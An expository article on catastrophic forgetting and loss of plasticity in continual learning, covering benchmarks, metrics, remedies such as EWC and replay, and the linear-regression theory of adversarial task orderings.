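# Worst-case catastrophic forgetting and loss of plasticity under adversarial task sequences

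## Continual learning, forgetting and plasticity

In continual learning, a model (the continual learner) trains on tasks one after another, with little or no access to data from earlier tasks. Each task is a batch of labeled training data that the model learns before the next batch arrives. Training on a new task can erase what a neural network learned from earlier ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. A long sequence of tasks can also make the network less able to learn anything new, which is called loss of plasticity.

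Catastrophic forgetting and loss of plasticity both cost money. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) report in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* that when new data come in, companies tend to retrain the whole network from scratch on all their data, because updating it on the new data alone ruins it.

### Training on one task after another

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights, written together as $\theta$. Training needs a loss $\ell(\theta)$, a number that grows as the network's outputs depart from the correct labels. Gradient descent works out how the loss changes with each parameter, moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats:

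$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \nabla \ell(\theta)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size. Engineers ordinarily shuffle the training data first, so that each small batch is a rough sample of everything the network has to learn and a step that helps on the batch usually helps overall.

Split MNIST is a popular exercise in which an image classifier learns its classes in turn. It divides the MNIST dataset, which holds 60,000 small grey images of handwritten digits, into five tasks: zeros and ones, then twos and threes, and so on up to eights and nines. The network trains on zeros and ones until it can tell them apart, then only on twos and threes. The loss now depends only on the twos and threes, so they alone determine how the parameters change, and nothing in the update rule keeps the parameters at values that suited the zeros and ones.

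Researchers knew early on that training a network on a new task would do some damage to what it had already learned, but they expected the damage to be small. Hinton and colleagues guessed in 1986 that the many small updates for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed in 1989 that they do not. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, recounts the experiment. McCloskey and Cohen taught a small network the 17 sums that involve a one (1+1 to 9+1 and 1+2 to 1+9) until it got them all right, and then trained it on the corresponding sums with a two. Correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five trials of the new material, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. People who learn two competing lists of word pairs also forget the first list, but gradually. This contrast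 led McCloskey and Cohen to choose the word "catastrophic".

The same network can learn both tasks if it trains on them mixed together, as van de Ven and colleagues point out, so a lack of capacity does not explain the collapse. Parameters that work for both tasks exist, but sequential training fails to find them or to stay there. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, measured the difference on 20 tasks, each made of MNIST digits rotated by a different angle. A network trained on the images of all tasks shuffled together, with five passes through the data, reached an average accuracy of 0.89, while the same type of network trained on the tasks in sequence, with five passes through each, ended at 0.43.

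Forgetting that looks total may also be easy to reverse. French describes a second test, "savings", which measures how long a network takes to relearn the old material. Some networks that failed every old question recovered the answers after very little retraining. Later work found networks that did not recover so quickly, so a score of zero on an old task does not show how much of the knowledge is gone.

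The difficulty of continual learning depends heavily on what the network knows at test time. For example, a network might learn to classify the ten digits two at a time. In the task-incremental setting, it is told which task each test image comes from, so for an image from the fourth task it only has to choose between six and seven. In the class-incremental setting, it isn't told the task and must choose among all ten digits, including pairs such as three and eight that it never saw together in training. In the domain-incremental setting, the question stays the same (such as whether the digit is even or odd) while the inputs change. Van de Ven and colleagues observe that forgetting is trivially avoidable in the task-incremental setting, because one can keep a separate network for each task. A claim that forgetting is or is not inevitable therefore means little unless it specifies the setting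 and the memory allowed.

### Losing the ability to learn

Unlike forgetting, which lowers performance on old tasks, loss of plasticity makes new tasks harder to learn. After hundreds of tasks, the digit classifier may take longer to learn a new task that is no harder than the first, or never reach the same accuracy. This is a problem even if its performance on the early tasks no longer matters. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, regard it as the more fundamental defect, since a system that cannot adapt becomes useless once its data change. In their main experiment, accuracy on newly learned image tasks fell from 89% early on to 77% at the 2,000th task, about the level of a linear model.

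Loss of plasticity can mean a reduced ability to fit incoming data or a reduced ability to generalize to new examples of the same task. Kumar, Marklund and Van Roy (2023) draw this distinction in *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization*. A network may memorize a new training set perfectly and still have lost some of its ability to generalize.

Methods against forgetting and methods against loss of plasticity can take almost the same form. Several methods against forgetting pull the parameters toward their values at the end of the previous task, to preserve what the network learned. To preserve plasticity, Kumar and colleagues pull the parameters toward their initial values instead, an approach they describe as "remembering how to learn", because a newly initialized network learns well.

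### Stability against plasticity

Continual learners must balance remembering old tasks against learning new ones, a tension known since the early 1980s as the stability-plasticity dilemma. Freezing all of a network's parameters after the first task prevents forgetting but also prevents further learning, while a network trained without constraints learns each new task and forgets the old ones. Every continual learner falls between these extremes.

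Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, showed both forgetting of an old task and difficulty learning a new one in a single experiment. They used Permuted MNIST, in which each task shuffles the pixels of every digit image by its own fixed random rule. Under plain gradient descent, the network learned task B but forgot task A. When they added a penalty that tied every weight equally to its value after task A, accuracy on A held up much better, but the network could no longer learn B properly, because the penalty protected weights that A hardly used as strictly as those A depended on.

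Kirkpatrick and colleagues think the trade-off need not be this harsh, at least for large networks. Many different parameter settings give the same performance on a task, so there is a good chance that one of the settings that solve task B lies close to the one found for task A. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, are more cautious. They note that reducing forgetting usually makes new tasks harder to learn, and suggest that either the network has no capacity left or the method uses its capacity inefficiently. Only in the second case could a better training method help without a larger network.

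### Three families of method

Surveys classify the remedies in various ways, and many methods combine more than one kind. A division into three families is common, and recent papers such as *Continual Learning as a Multiphase Moving-Boundary Problem* (2026) and *SPARS* (2026) still use it, though *SPARS* adds hybrids as a fourth group. The most useful way to distinguish the families is by what they carry over from earlier tasks.

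Regularization-based methods keep the old parameter values, along with an estimate of how much each one matters. The classic example is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed as the cure for the over-strict penalty just described. While the network learns task B, it minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_B(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2} F_i \left(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i}\right)^2$$

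where $\mathcal{L}_B$ is the loss on B, $\theta^*_{A,i}$ is the value of parameter $i$ after task A, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the old task against the new. The factor $F_i$, taken from a statistical quantity called the Fisher information, estimates how sharply performance on A would suffer if that parameter moved. One can picture a spring on each parameter, stiff where A depends on it and slack elsewhere. A replication under the same title by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) confirmed that EWC forgets far less than naive training and learns new tasks slightly less efficiently. The weak point is $F_i$. Importance is hard to estimate in a deep network, and as tasks pile up so do the stiff springs: *Relative Parameter Importance in Task-Agnostic Replay-Free Continual Learning* (2026) blames methods of this kind for over-constraining the network until its plasticity suffers.

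In its simplest form, replay stores some examples from each old task and mixes them into the new training, so that the loss includes the old tasks again. A fairly small number of examples is often enough, since keeping a skill takes less training than acquiring it. Gradient Episodic Memory, the method of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, uses the stored examples to check each update. If an update would raise the loss on the stored examples of any old task, the method replaces it with the nearest update that would not. On the rotated digits this brought the sequential learner to 0.89, level with shuffled training, but the memory had room for 5,120 examples when all 20 tasks together had only 20,000. The check also assumes that the stored examples represent the old tasks fairly. *In Two Minds about Lifelong Learning* (2026) judges the number of samples required for complex data to be prohibitive, and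 privacy rules may forbid storing any. Some methods therefore train a second network to generate imitations of the old data, and their success depends on the quality of those imitations.

The third family gives each task its own parameters and leaves the old ones unchanged. A method may add new units for every task, or reserve part of a fixed network and freeze it afterwards. In the extreme case, each task has its own network, so nothing is forgotten but no task benefits from another. A growing network needs more space with every task, and a fixed one eventually runs out. The method must also select the right part of the network for each input. When no label identifies that part, the learner has to infer it, and van de Ven and colleagues note that this inference is itself a class-incremental problem. Forgetting can therefore still occur in the component that makes the selection, even though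 the task parameters are frozen.

### How researchers measure the two failures

The theory of forgetting mostly works with the loss on old tasks. Benchmarks mostly report accuracy, so in this section forgetting means a drop in accuracy. The usual procedure, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato set out, is to test the network on every task each time it finishes one. The results fill a table whose entry $R_{i,j}$ is the accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $i$. With $T$ tasks, the average of the last row gives the final average accuracy, and the change on old tasks since they were new gives the backward transfer:

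$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\right)$$

A large negative value indicates catastrophic forgetting. Average accuracy alone does not reveal it, because a learner that scores 0% on the first of two tasks and 100% on the second has the same average as one that does the reverse.

Chaudhry and colleagues measure forgetting from the best accuracy the network ever had on a task. In their example, accuracy on the first task rises from 0.7 to 0.8 while the network learns the second task, then falls to 0.6 and later 0.5. Backward transfer gives a loss of 0.2, while their measure gives 0.3 because it includes the 0.1 that was gained and then lost. They also define "intransigence" as the accuracy gap on the newest task between a reference model trained on all the data so far and the continual learner.

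Intransigence measures plasticity only roughly, because a network can do badly on a new task for reasons other than a lost ability to learn. Dohare and colleagues argue that in Chaudhry and colleagues' own experiments, the difficulty with new tasks came mainly from old output units interfering with the new ones, and that it nearly vanished once those units were removed. Kumar and colleagues instead record the average accuracy during training on each task, which is higher when a network learns faster, and look for a decline from task to task. As they state, this works if all tasks are equally hard. That assumption may not hold on a sequence designed to do harm, where harder tasks would lower the score of even a healthy network. The network should then be compared with a fresh one trained on the same task.

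These measures also average over tasks, so they can be low even when a learner has completely forgotten one task. If a learner masters ten tasks and then loses one of the first nine completely while keeping the rest, its mean forgetting is only 0.11.

### Who picks the order

Standard benchmarks either fix the order of tasks or choose it at random. Split MNIST usually runs from zeros and ones to eights and nines, as in the experiments of Chaudhry and colleagues. Kirkpatrick and colleagues drew their pixel permutations at random, and they randomized the order of the games when they trained a network to play ten Atari games. Dohare and colleagues drew pairs of image classes at random and repeated the experiment 30 times with different sequences. Thirty runs give a fair picture of the typical sequence, but if only one sequence in a million were ruinous, they would almost certainly miss it.

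Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, give an example in which task order matters in practice. A company trains a pedestrian detector for a self-driving car by driving in one region until the detector works there, then shipping the car to the next. The regions are the tasks, and the itinerary is their order. The detector should end up working in every region it has visited, though it trains on only one at a time. An engineer who controlled the itinerary could choose a route that causes little forgetting and return to regions where the detector had gotten worse. But the itinerary may depend on the weather or on which permit arrives first, and the footage may come from a supplier who wants the detector to fail. How much can a learner forget, and how much of its ability to learn can it lose, when someone else, or chance,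 picks the sequence?

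## What would count as unbounded forgetting or complete loss of plasticity

Much of the theory of worst-case forgetting concerns a linear model, the simplest learner that forgets, and uses the definitions that Evron and colleagues gave for it in 2022. The model computes $f(x) = w^\top x$, so its parameters are a list of weights $w$. Task $m$ consists of a matrix $X_m$, whose rows are the inputs, and a vector $y_m$ of correct labels. The learner starts with all weights at zero. At step $t$ it receives task $\tau(t)$, where $\tau$ is the task ordering, and runs gradient descent on that task alone until it fits the labels exactly, which leaves it with weights $w_t$. After $k$ steps, its forgetting on the task collection $S$ is the average loss on the tasks it has seen:

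$$F_{\tau,S}(k) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=1}^{k}\left\|X_{\tau(t)}w_k - y_{\tau(t)}\right\|^2$$

Forgetting in this section is therefore a loss, not a drop in accuracy. Worst-case forgetting is the supremum of this loss, $\sup_S F_{\tau,S}(k)$, which is the lowest value that it does not exceed for any task collection the assumptions allow. Evron and colleagues call forgetting under an ordering catastrophic if this supremum does not tend to zero as $k$ grows.

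Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), in *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*, define forgetting slightly differently, as the average increase in the loss on each task since the learner finished it. For a learner that fits every task exactly, the two definitions agree up to a constant factor, because the loss on each task was zero when the learner finished it. A frozen model, which never updates its weights, forgets nothing by the 2025 definition because its loss on old tasks never increases. The 2022 formula still assigns it high forgetting, even though it never learned the tasks, because its average loss is as high as an untrained model's. An upper bound on the average loss always bounds forgetting in the 2025 sense, but a high average loss is evidence of forgetting only if the learner had mastered the tasks when they arrived.

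Doan and colleagues instead measured forgetting by how far a model's outputs on old tasks drift, but *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (2025) argues that this drift can be large even when the model is improving on those tasks. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) seeks a definition that fits any learner, based on how consistent the learner's behavior stays from one update to the next. The average loss is still used for linear models, for example in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2026).

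Like the benchmark measures, this average can hide the loss of a single task. Suppose the first task has the single input $(1, 0)$ with label 0, and the second has the single input $(1/\sqrt2,\, 1/\sqrt2)$ with label $1/\sqrt2$. The weights $(0, 1)$ solve both. The learner starts at $(0, 0)$, which already fits the first task. Gradient descent on the second task moves the weights to the nearest point that fits it, $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, where the model outputs ½ on the first task instead of 0, a loss of ¼. If the second task then repeats forever, the weights and this loss don't change, but the average over $k$ steps is $1/(4k)$, which tends to zero. No other pair of tasks does worse under this ordering, so the ordering is not catastrophic by the definition, even though the learner never fits the first task again. The definition works better for orderings that keep returning to every task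 at a steady rate, because the average can then vanish only if the loss on each task does.

### Four claims about bad forgetting

Calling forgetting "catastrophic" in this sense is a fairly weak claim. Forgetting that settled at 0.01 would qualify, even though it could be as high as 1 under the assumptions of Evron and colleagues.

A stronger claim is that forgetting comes arbitrarily close to that ceiling. Evron and colleagues prove this for the linear learner by showing that worst-case forgetting over $k$ tasks, each seen once, comes within a constant times $1/\sqrt{k}$ of 1. The task collection may differ for each $k$, so the theorem doesn't provide a single infinite sequence along which forgetting approaches 1.

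It is a different matter again to say that forgetting grows without limit, since that requires there to be no ceiling at all.

Finally, later training can sometimes undo even maximal forgetting. A linear learner that has forgotten almost everything can recover any single old task perfectly by training on it again, if the data are still available. It may forget other tasks as a result, but its weights never end up farther from a solution to all the tasks than they were at the start. Forgetting is irreversible only if the old data are gone or the learner can no longer learn from them, and the second of these is a loss of plasticity.

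### Where the ceiling comes from

Without assumptions about the tasks, unbounded forgetting is easy to produce and means little. Suppose a model with one weight, $f(x) = wx$, learns that the input 1 has label 0, then that the same input has label $M$. It ends with $w = M$, and its squared loss on the first task is $M^2$, which can be arbitrarily large. The two tasks contradict each other, so even a learner that stored both examples could do no better overall than $w = M/2$, with a loss of $M^2/4$ on each.

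One way to handle contradictory tasks is to subtract the unavoidable loss. Hu and Duan (2026) do this in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* with the excess risk, which is the total loss over all tasks minus the lowest total that any single model could achieve. In the example, the learner that stored both examples has an excess risk of zero, and the sequential learner has an excess risk of $M^2/2$. This excess counts as damage if the old label is still correct, but if the world has changed, the learner ought to forget that label.

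Evron and colleagues exclude contradictions instead. They assume that the tasks are jointly realizable, so that some weights $w^\star$ solve all of them, and that $w^\star$ has length at most 1. They also assume that the data are bounded, so that multiplying a vector by $X_m$ never makes it longer. For any task $m$, the ceiling then follows in one line:

$$\|X_m w_k - y_m\|^2 = \|X_m(w_k - w^\star)\|^2 \le \|w_k - w^\star\|^2 \le \|w_0 - w^\star\|^2 = \|w^\star\|^2 \le 1$$

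The first inequality uses the bound on the data. The second holds because each step moves the learner to the nearest point that fits the current task. Since $w^\star$ also fits that task, the step cannot increase the distance to $w^\star$.

Joint realizability alone does not bound forgetting. In the two-task example with the weights $(0, 1)$, multiplying both labels by $M$ changes only their units. The weights $(0, M)$ still solve both tasks, but the loss on the first becomes $M^2/4$. The known bounds therefore carry a factor $R^2\|w^\star\|^2$, where $R$ bounds the size of the data, and Evron, Levinstein and colleagues describe this factor as generally unavoidable. Any bound also depends on the training rule. If its gradient steps are too large, a learner can move away from $w^\star$ at every step, and its loss can grow without limit on the same bounded tasks.

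Evron and colleagues consider joint realizability a reasonable assumption for networks with far more parameters than the data require. It is much less plausible when an attacker chooses the labels.

Accuracy cannot fall below zero. A classifier that has lost all information about ten equally common digits still gets about 10% right by guessing, and it can do worse if later training teaches it wrong answers. The usual loss for classifiers can keep rising even after accuracy reaches zero, because it grows as the model becomes more confident in a wrong answer. Unbounded forgetting, as measured by the loss, could therefore mean that accuracy fell to zero early on and stayed there.

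### Forgetting is not regret

Online learning, an older branch of theory, also studies learners that face hostile sequences, but it mostly measures regret. At each step the learner makes a prediction before it sees the right answer, and regret is its loss on those predictions minus the loss of the best fixed model. When the tasks are jointly realizable, the best fixed model has no loss, so the average regret is

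$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=1}^{k}\left\|X_{\tau(t)}w_{t-1} - y_{\tau(t)}\right\|^2$$

The regret formula uses the weights $w_{t-1}$ instead of $w_k$ but is otherwise the same as the forgetting formula. Regret therefore measures error on the next task, while forgetting measures error on the tasks already seen.

Forgetting can be high while regret is low, and vice versa. Suppose that the $t$-th task has a 1 in position $t$ of its input, zeros elsewhere, and the label 1. The learner sets one new weight per task and never changes the others, so it forgets nothing. But it predicts 0 on every new task, so its average regret is 1. (The solution to all $k$ tasks has length $\sqrt{k}$, beyond the bound of 1.) Regret is low on the sequences that Evron and colleagues built to force maximal forgetting. Consecutive tasks are so similar that the learner has almost no loss on each one when it arrives, but the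 small changes add up until the last task has almost nothing in common with most of the earlier ones.

Under their assumptions, the linear learner in fact has low regret on every sequence. When it fits a task, the squared distance to $w^\star$ shrinks by at least the loss it had on that task just before, and so

$$\sum_{t=1}^{k}\left\|X_{\tau(t)}w_{t-1} - y_{\tau(t)}\right\|^2 \le \sum_{t=1}^{k}\left(\|w_{t-1}-w^\star\|^2 - \|w_t-w^\star\|^2\right) \le \|w^\star\|^2 \le 1$$

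The average regret is at most $1/k$ against any adversary, but forgetting can still come arbitrarily close to its upper bound. A guarantee of low regret, even against an adversary, therefore does not limit forgetting.

### How much plasticity is gone

Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, find that some researchers measure plasticity by how fast a network learns, some by how well it does after a fixed amount of training, and some by how it compares with a randomly initialized network. Wang and colleagues use the fraction of the initial loss that a given number of gradient steps removes.

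Rosseau, Müller and Nowé (2026), in *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry*, use a similar fraction but count only the loss that the network could avoid. Let $\Delta_\tau(\theta)$ be the loss on task $\tau$ (here a task, not an ordering) above the lowest loss that any setting of the parameters could reach, and let $\theta_t^\tau$ be the parameters after $t$ steps of training on the task. The fraction of avoidable loss removed is

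$$\rho_{\tau,t}(\theta) = 1 - \frac{\Delta_\tau(\theta_t^\tau)}{\Delta_\tau(\theta)}$$

and the plasticity of the parameters $\theta$ is the average of this fraction over a distribution of tasks. Without the subtraction, a network that was always too small for a task would seem to have lost plasticity. The reverse mistake is to infer plasticity from size. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, note that a network with a billion parameters may be able to represent a rich class of functions, yet gradient descent cannot find them if all its units are saturated, meaning that their outputs no longer respond to small changes in their inputs.

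By any of these measures, plasticity depends on the set of tasks, the training rule and the amount of training. The rule matters because a model that cannot learn anything while frozen may still have weights that are an excellent starting point for gradient descent.

In the mildest form of plasticity loss, the network learns more slowly but eventually performs as well. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) trained a language model first on math problems in Chinese, then on programming problems in English, then on general questions in French. The later tasks became slightly harder to fit, but the loss of plasticity remained limited. A partial loss is more serious, because the network performs worse even after ample training. Dohare and colleagues found a decline to the level of a shallow network, which is severe but not complete, since shallow networks can still learn.

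Loss of plasticity is complete when the training rule cannot reduce the training loss on any new task in a stated class. Wang and colleagues construct an example for a class of one task, using a network with one hidden layer and output weights of zero. The target is +1 on one input, −1 on another and 0 on the rest. The hidden layer produces the same output for the first two inputs, so their contributions to the gradient of the output weights cancel. The hidden layer gets no gradient because the output weights are zero. Gradient descent therefore never changes the network, whatever the step size or number of steps. In contrast, a single step removes nearly all of the training loss in a sufficiently wide network with random hidden weights. The stuck network's hidden layer still distinguishes most of the inputs, though, and gradient descent would make progress on many other labelings of them.

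The class should contain only tasks that a fresh network of the same kind does learn, rather than all tasks. Rosseau and colleagues show why with the matrix $K = JJ^\top$, where $J$ contains the derivative of every output on the task's data with respect to every parameter. A small gradient step changes the outputs by $-\eta K g$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs. The rank of $K$ cannot exceed the number of parameters, so if a task has more outputs than the network has parameters, a gradient step cannot move the outputs in some directions. This is as true of a new network as of an old one, so the existence of a task that a network cannot learn is not evidence that it has lost plasticity.

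A severe loss of plasticity is not necessarily permanent. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, say that a network has lost plasticity if it optimizes less effectively than a randomly initialized one, and that it may later recover. They give the example of dead units, whose output is constant on all the current data. The parameters feeding a dead unit stay frozen unless its inputs shift in a suitable direction. If every unit in a layer is dead, the loss of plasticity may be nearly complete on the current inputs but end when they change.

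*Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of plasticity as a trap, a region of parameter space that gradient descent cannot leave once it has entered. The paper focuses mainly on traps that hold regardless of the data. One such trap consists of networks with duplicate units, which receive identical updates and so remain duplicates. A network in this trap can still learn whatever a smaller network without the duplicates could, so the loss is only partial. It is also permanent only under unmodified gradient descent. In some of the paper's experiments, networks began to escape after a single step with a little random noise added to the gradient.

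All these grades refer to how well a network fits its training data, not to how well it generalizes.

*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) does not measure plasticity on successive tasks, because they may differ in difficulty. Lyle and colleagues (2023) used separate test tasks. They copied the network at various points in its training and gave each copy 2,000 steps to match random target functions. The targets are drawn from the same distribution for every copy, so a decline reflects changes in the network rather than differences between the tasks in the sequence.

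### Who picks the sequence

The worst case depends on what the person or process behind the sequence can choose.

The weakest adversary picks tasks at random. Evron and colleagues study this case, with every task equally likely at every step, and average forgetting over the orderings. That average can be low even if some orderings cause severe forgetting, as long as those orderings are rare enough.

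Someone who can only order the tasks cannot change the tasks themselves. The company with the pedestrian detector, for example, can choose only the order in which it visits the regions. In a collection of linear problems, if every input of each task is orthogonal to every input of the other tasks, no ordering causes forgetting.

An adversary who designs the tasks has far more power, and the worst-case forgetting defined above assumes this kind of adversary, since it fixes the ordering and takes the supremum over all task collections. When each task appears once in the listed order, designing the collection amounts to designing the whole sequence. Under a random ordering, the adversary designs the tasks but chance determines their order, so a theorem about "the worst case under random orderings" is worst-case only over the choice of tasks.

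Data poisoning means altering data that somebody else collected. Hu and Duan describe an attacker who perturbs the data of some tasks, with a budget that limits the perturbation's average squared size. They distinguish attacks by how many tasks they hit, how large the budget is, and whether the perturbation shifts the data in a consistent direction or adds zero-mean noise. They call an attack "unbounded" if the budget per attacked task grows at least in proportion to the total number of tasks. The term refers to the attacker's budget, not to how much the learner forgets. An attacker with a small budget may do less harm than someone who designs tasks from scratch, but poisoned labels can contradict the clean ones, in which case the upper bound that joint realizability provides no longer applies.

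An opponent may also fix the sequence in advance or react to the learner. Reacting gives no advantage to an opponent who designs the tasks and knows a deterministic learner exactly, because that opponent can simulate the learner beforehand and write down the same sequence. Reacting can help if the learner makes random choices, such as which old examples to replay, or if the opponent cannot foresee the data. Hu and Duan's attacker reacts, since it knows the model's current state and the current dataset when it chooses the perturbation.

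### One learner or every learner

"Some sequence causes forgetting of at least $c$" can be a claim about one learner or about many. Write $F(A, S)$ for the forgetting of learner $A$ on sequence $S$. The claim about a particular learner $A$ is

$$\exists S:\; F(A,S) \ge c$$

and the claim about every learner in a class $\mathcal{A}$ is

$$\forall A \in \mathcal{A}\;\; \exists S:\; F(A,S) \ge c$$

The maximal-forgetting theorem of Evron and colleagues is of the first form. It concerns a linear model trained by plain gradient descent until it fits each task, with no protection against forgetting. A different learner might handle the same sequence without trouble.

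In the second form, the sequence may depend on the learner. When the tasks are jointly realizable, no fixed sequence can defeat every learner, because a learner whose weights start at $w^\star$ and never change has no loss on any task. To defeat every learner, an opponent must tailor the sequence to each one or draw it at random.

Even then, the class $\mathcal{A}$ must exclude some learners that succeed trivially. A learner that stores all its data and trains a new model on everything after each task does not forget jointly realizable tasks, as long as training from scratch works. It also does not lose plasticity, because every model it trains is new. A theorem about all learners must therefore limit memory. It must also require the learner to learn the tasks, because a model frozen from the start has nothing to forget.

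Hu and Duan's main negative result applies to every regularization-based method of the form they consider. They treat attack and defense as a game in which the defender chooses how strongly to tie the weights to their previous values, and the attacker then chooses the most damaging perturbation. They prove that if the attacker can poison a fixed share of all tasks and shift the data consistently, there are problems on which no choice by the defender guarantees that the excess risk tends to zero. The theorem does not cover replay, which they include only in their experiments. In terms of the four claims, it shows only that the defender cannot guarantee that the damage vanishes, not that the damage reaches a ceiling or grows forever.

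## Task sequences that make a linear learner forget almost everything

Evron and colleagues use mostly plane geometry to prove that a linear model's forgetting can come arbitrarily close to its upper bound. As before, the data are bounded and some weight vector $w^\star$ of length at most 1 solves every task, so the upper bound is 1.

### Training as projection

The model is overparameterized, meaning each task has fewer independent examples than the model has weights, so infinitely many weight vectors fit the task exactly. These vectors form the task's solution space, which is a line if the task leaves one direction free and a plane if it leaves two. All the solution spaces pass through $w^\star$ because $w^\star$ solves every task.

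The gradient of the squared loss on a task is $2X^\top(Xw-y)$, a combination of the task's inputs. Training therefore moves the weights only in directions that those inputs span, never sideways along the solution space, and it stops at the point of the solution space nearest to where it began. Writing $X$ and $y$ for the data of the task at step $t$, the update is

$$w_t = w_{t-1} + X^{+}\left(y - Xw_{t-1}\right)$$

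where the pseudoinverse $X^+$ converts the prediction errors into the smallest change of weights that removes them. Substituting $y = Xw^\star$ and subtracting $w^\star$ from both sides gives

$$w_t - w^\star = \left(I - X^{+}X\right)\left(w_{t-1}-w^\star\right) = P_t\left(w_{t-1}-w^\star\right)$$

The vector $w - w^\star$ is the learner's error vector, and $P_t$ is the orthogonal projection onto the directions that the task leaves free. Learning a task thus removes the part of the error vector that affects predictions on that task and leaves the rest alone. By Pythagoras,

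$$\|w_t-w^\star\|^2 = \|w_{t-1}-w^\star\|^2 - \|w_t-w_{t-1}\|^2$$

so the distance to $w^\star$ never grows. It shrinks a lot when the learner takes a large step and hardly at all when it takes a small one.

For tasks with a single example, this is the method that Kaczmarz published in 1937 for solving linear equations one at a time. Later work on it mostly asked how fast the weights approach $w^\star$, which can be arbitrarily slow. Forgetting is a different quantity:

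$$F(k) \le \frac1k\sum_{t=1}^{k}\left\|(I-P_t)(w_k-w^\star)\right\|^2$$

The right-hand side is the average squared distance from the current weights to the solution spaces of the tasks seen so far. The two sides are equal when, for example, every task consists of one input of length 1. Just after the learner fits a task, the distance from its weights to that task's solution space is zero. Later tasks can raise this distance almost to the distance between the weights and $w^\star$, even though that distance keeps falling.

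### Two tasks

With two tasks, the learner can forget only the earlier one. How much it forgets depends on the angles between the directions that the two sets of inputs span. If each task has one input, there is a single angle. With more inputs, there can be several, called principal angles. The first is the angle between the closest pair of directions, one from each task. Each later one is the angle between the closest pair among the directions perpendicular to those already chosen. Two planes that meet like the pages of a half-open book have a principal angle of 0 along the spine and another equal to the angle between the pages.

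Evron and colleagues show that the learner forgets nothing, whatever the labels, exactly when every principal angle is 0 or 90 degrees. At 90 degrees, changing the weights to suit the new inputs has no effect on predictions for the old ones. At 0 degrees the tasks share a direction, and because $w^\star$ solves both, they agree about it. For instance, a new task that contains all the old examples and some extra ones causes no forgetting. In general, forgetting after two tasks is at most

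$$\tfrac12\max_i\,\cos^2\theta_i\,\sin^2\theta_i$$

where the $\theta_i$ are the principal angles. This peaks at ⅛ when an angle is 45 degrees, as in the two-task example of the previous section, where the loss on the earlier task was ¼ and the average over both tasks was half that.

Ramasesh and colleagues found a similar pattern in experiments on large networks, which forgot little when tasks were very similar or very different. Doan and colleagues had instead concluded that more similar tasks carry a higher risk of forgetting. Evron and colleagues trace this disagreement to a loose upper bound that depends only on the smallest principal angle. In one of their examples, the bound is ¼ but the actual forgetting is zero.

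### Ten lines in a plane

A long sequence of tasks can cause much more forgetting than any single step suggests. Suppose a model has two weights and $w^\star = (1, 0)$. Each task has one input of length 1, so the weights that solve it form a line through $w^\star$. The learner sees ten tasks, whose lines make angles of 0°, 10°, 20°, …, 90° with the horizontal axis, in that order. The line at angle $\varphi$ corresponds to the input $(-\sin\varphi, \cos\varphi)$ with label $-\sin\varphi$. The learner starts at $(0,0)$, which already lies on the 0° line, with an error vector of length 1.

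Each subsequent task turns the error vector by 10 degrees and multiplies its length by $\cos 10^\circ$, or 0.985. After nine turns, the squared length is $(\cos^2 10^\circ)^9 = 0.759$, and the vector lies along the 90° line. The loss on the task at angle $\varphi$ is then $0.759\cos^2\varphi$.

| Angle of the solution line | Loss when the task arrives | Loss after all ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0.759 |
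| 10° | 0.030 | 0.736 |
| 20° | 0.029 | 0.670 |
| 30° | 0.028 | 0.569 |
| 40° | 0.028 | 0.446 |
| 50° | 0.027 | 0.314 |
| 60° | 0.026 | 0.190 |
| 70° | 0.025 | 0.089 |
| 80° | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| 90° | 0.024 | 0 |

The squared cosines of the ten angles add up to 5, so forgetting is $0.759 \times 5/10$, or about 0.38. The learner's loss on each new task, measured before training on it, was never much above 0.03. These losses add up to only 0.24, exactly the drop in squared distance to $w^\star$, from 1 to 0.76. Because the learner had so little to learn at each step, it made little progress toward the common solution, while its error rotated toward a direction that strongly affects the loss on the early tasks.

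The tasks between 0° and 90° cause all of this forgetting. Without them, the learner would go straight from the 0° line to the 90° line and land exactly on $w^\star$, because the two lines are perpendicular. It would also reach $w^\star$ if it saw all ten tasks in reverse order, because the 90° task would come first and leave no error for the later tasks to rotate.

### From one half to almost one

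With $k$ evenly spaced lines, forgetting is exactly

$$\frac12\left(\cos^2\frac{90^\circ}{k-1}\right)^{k-1}$$

The bracketed factor, raised to its power, tends to 1 as the lines get closer together, so the error vector keeps almost its full length. A hundred lines give 0.49, but no number of evenly spaced lines gives more than ½, because the learner still does well on tasks near the end of the sequence, whose solution lines are close to the last one.

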